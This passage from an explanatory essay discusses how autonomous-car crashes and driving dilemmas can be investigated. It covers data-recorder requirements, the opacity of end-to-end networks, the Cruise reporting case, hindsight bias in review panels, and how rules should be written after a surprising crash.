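When a car has made such a choice, investigators need to reconstruct what it could have done as well as what it did. The UN rules require a data recorder, and a proposed amendment from May 2026 specified camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 50 km/h, the 7 seconds before an event cover the last 97 m of the approach to the float, which is enough to judge whether the car should have been going more slowly.

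Images alone won't show why the car braked or swerved. A reviewer would also need:

- the people and objects the car had detected, with their estimated positions and speeds
- the trajectories it considered and the risk it assigned to each person, if it computed either
- any monitor alarms, handovers or instructions from remote staff
- the exact version of the network, with its complete inputs, so that engineers can run the same moment again

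If the car braked in its lane because it estimated the risk to each person at 0.22 when it was really 0.30, the first two items show that the cause was a factual error. Without them, the crash looks the same as one caused by a car whose policy is not to redirect danger.

Many end-to-end networks compute no such estimates. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that these networks' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. This is also a problem for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a clarification proposed by SAE would require a root-cause analysis of any collision in the manufacturer's road tests and, if the system had contributed, evidence of a correction before approval. A company that can't explain its network's choice may only be able to show that the retrained network no longer makes it. The UN group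 has end-to-end systems on its agenda for the week of 7 December 2026.

Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant system failed, whether the car had started a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff were involved. Such a report would have covered the main facts of the Cruise crash, but it would not include the options the car rejected, which matter most in a dilemma.

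Investigators also have to receive the record. California's regulators said the video Cruise first showed them ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's lawyers found that staff had tried to play the full video, that some officials had probably not seen all of it because of a poor internet connection, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal government and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Britain's Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. This may make companies more willing to explain what their cars did.

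### Learning from a surprise without hindsight

People judge decisions differently once they know the outcome. In an experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), participants read about a surgeon who recommended an operation with a known risk of death. They rated the decision as worse when the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions. The same would happen with the car beside the float. If it swerves towards the motorcyclist, he has a 55% chance of surviving. Reviewers who know that he died will probably consider the swerve reckless, even though others would have considered it clever.

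Under all three standards, whether a choice was right depends on the risks at the time or on who was already in danger, not on what happened afterwards. To keep the outcome from influencing its verdict, a review panel can view the record only up to the moment of the choice and write the verdict down before learning what happened.

The panel should also look at cases in which nobody was hurt. If cars swerved a hundred times, with a true 45% chance of killing a rider each time, about 45 riders would die. A panel that received only fatal crashes would see those deaths but none of the 55 or so escapes, and would conclude that swerving was much more dangerous than it is.

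A death provides some evidence about risk. Suppose engineers think the motorcyclist's true risk of death was equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.60. After he dies, the probability that it was 0.60 rises from 50% to 67%, since 0.60 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.67. They should adjust their risk estimate, but his death gives them no reason to change how they weigh expected deaths against the prohibition on redirecting danger.

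The panel then has to decide whether the surprise calls for a new rule. If the car's perception was wrong, or its policy broke a rule that covered the case, the rules can stay as they are, and the engineers have to repair the perception or retrain the policy. If the specification had no answer, or had one that the panel rejected before seeing the outcome, somebody has to write a new rule, and the panel should date it so that nobody judges earlier choices by it.

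A rule written in response to one crash tends to fit that crash too closely. After the Cruise case, drafters might have prohibited cars from ever moving after a collision, but that rule would also keep a car on a railway crossing after a minor bump, or beside a burning lorry. Drafters can look for such cases before adopting a rule, using the same kind of search that finds dilemmas in simulation. A better rule might require the car to stay still until it has established that nobody is underneath or in its way, unless staying puts someone in greater danger.

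UN experts have been discussing a similar exception, which would leave the decision to move a car after a collision to a person who can look under it. Normally a car without a human to take over must verify that its automated system still works before it drives on. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to clarify that somebody may need to move the car sooner, for example a police officer who drives it manually.
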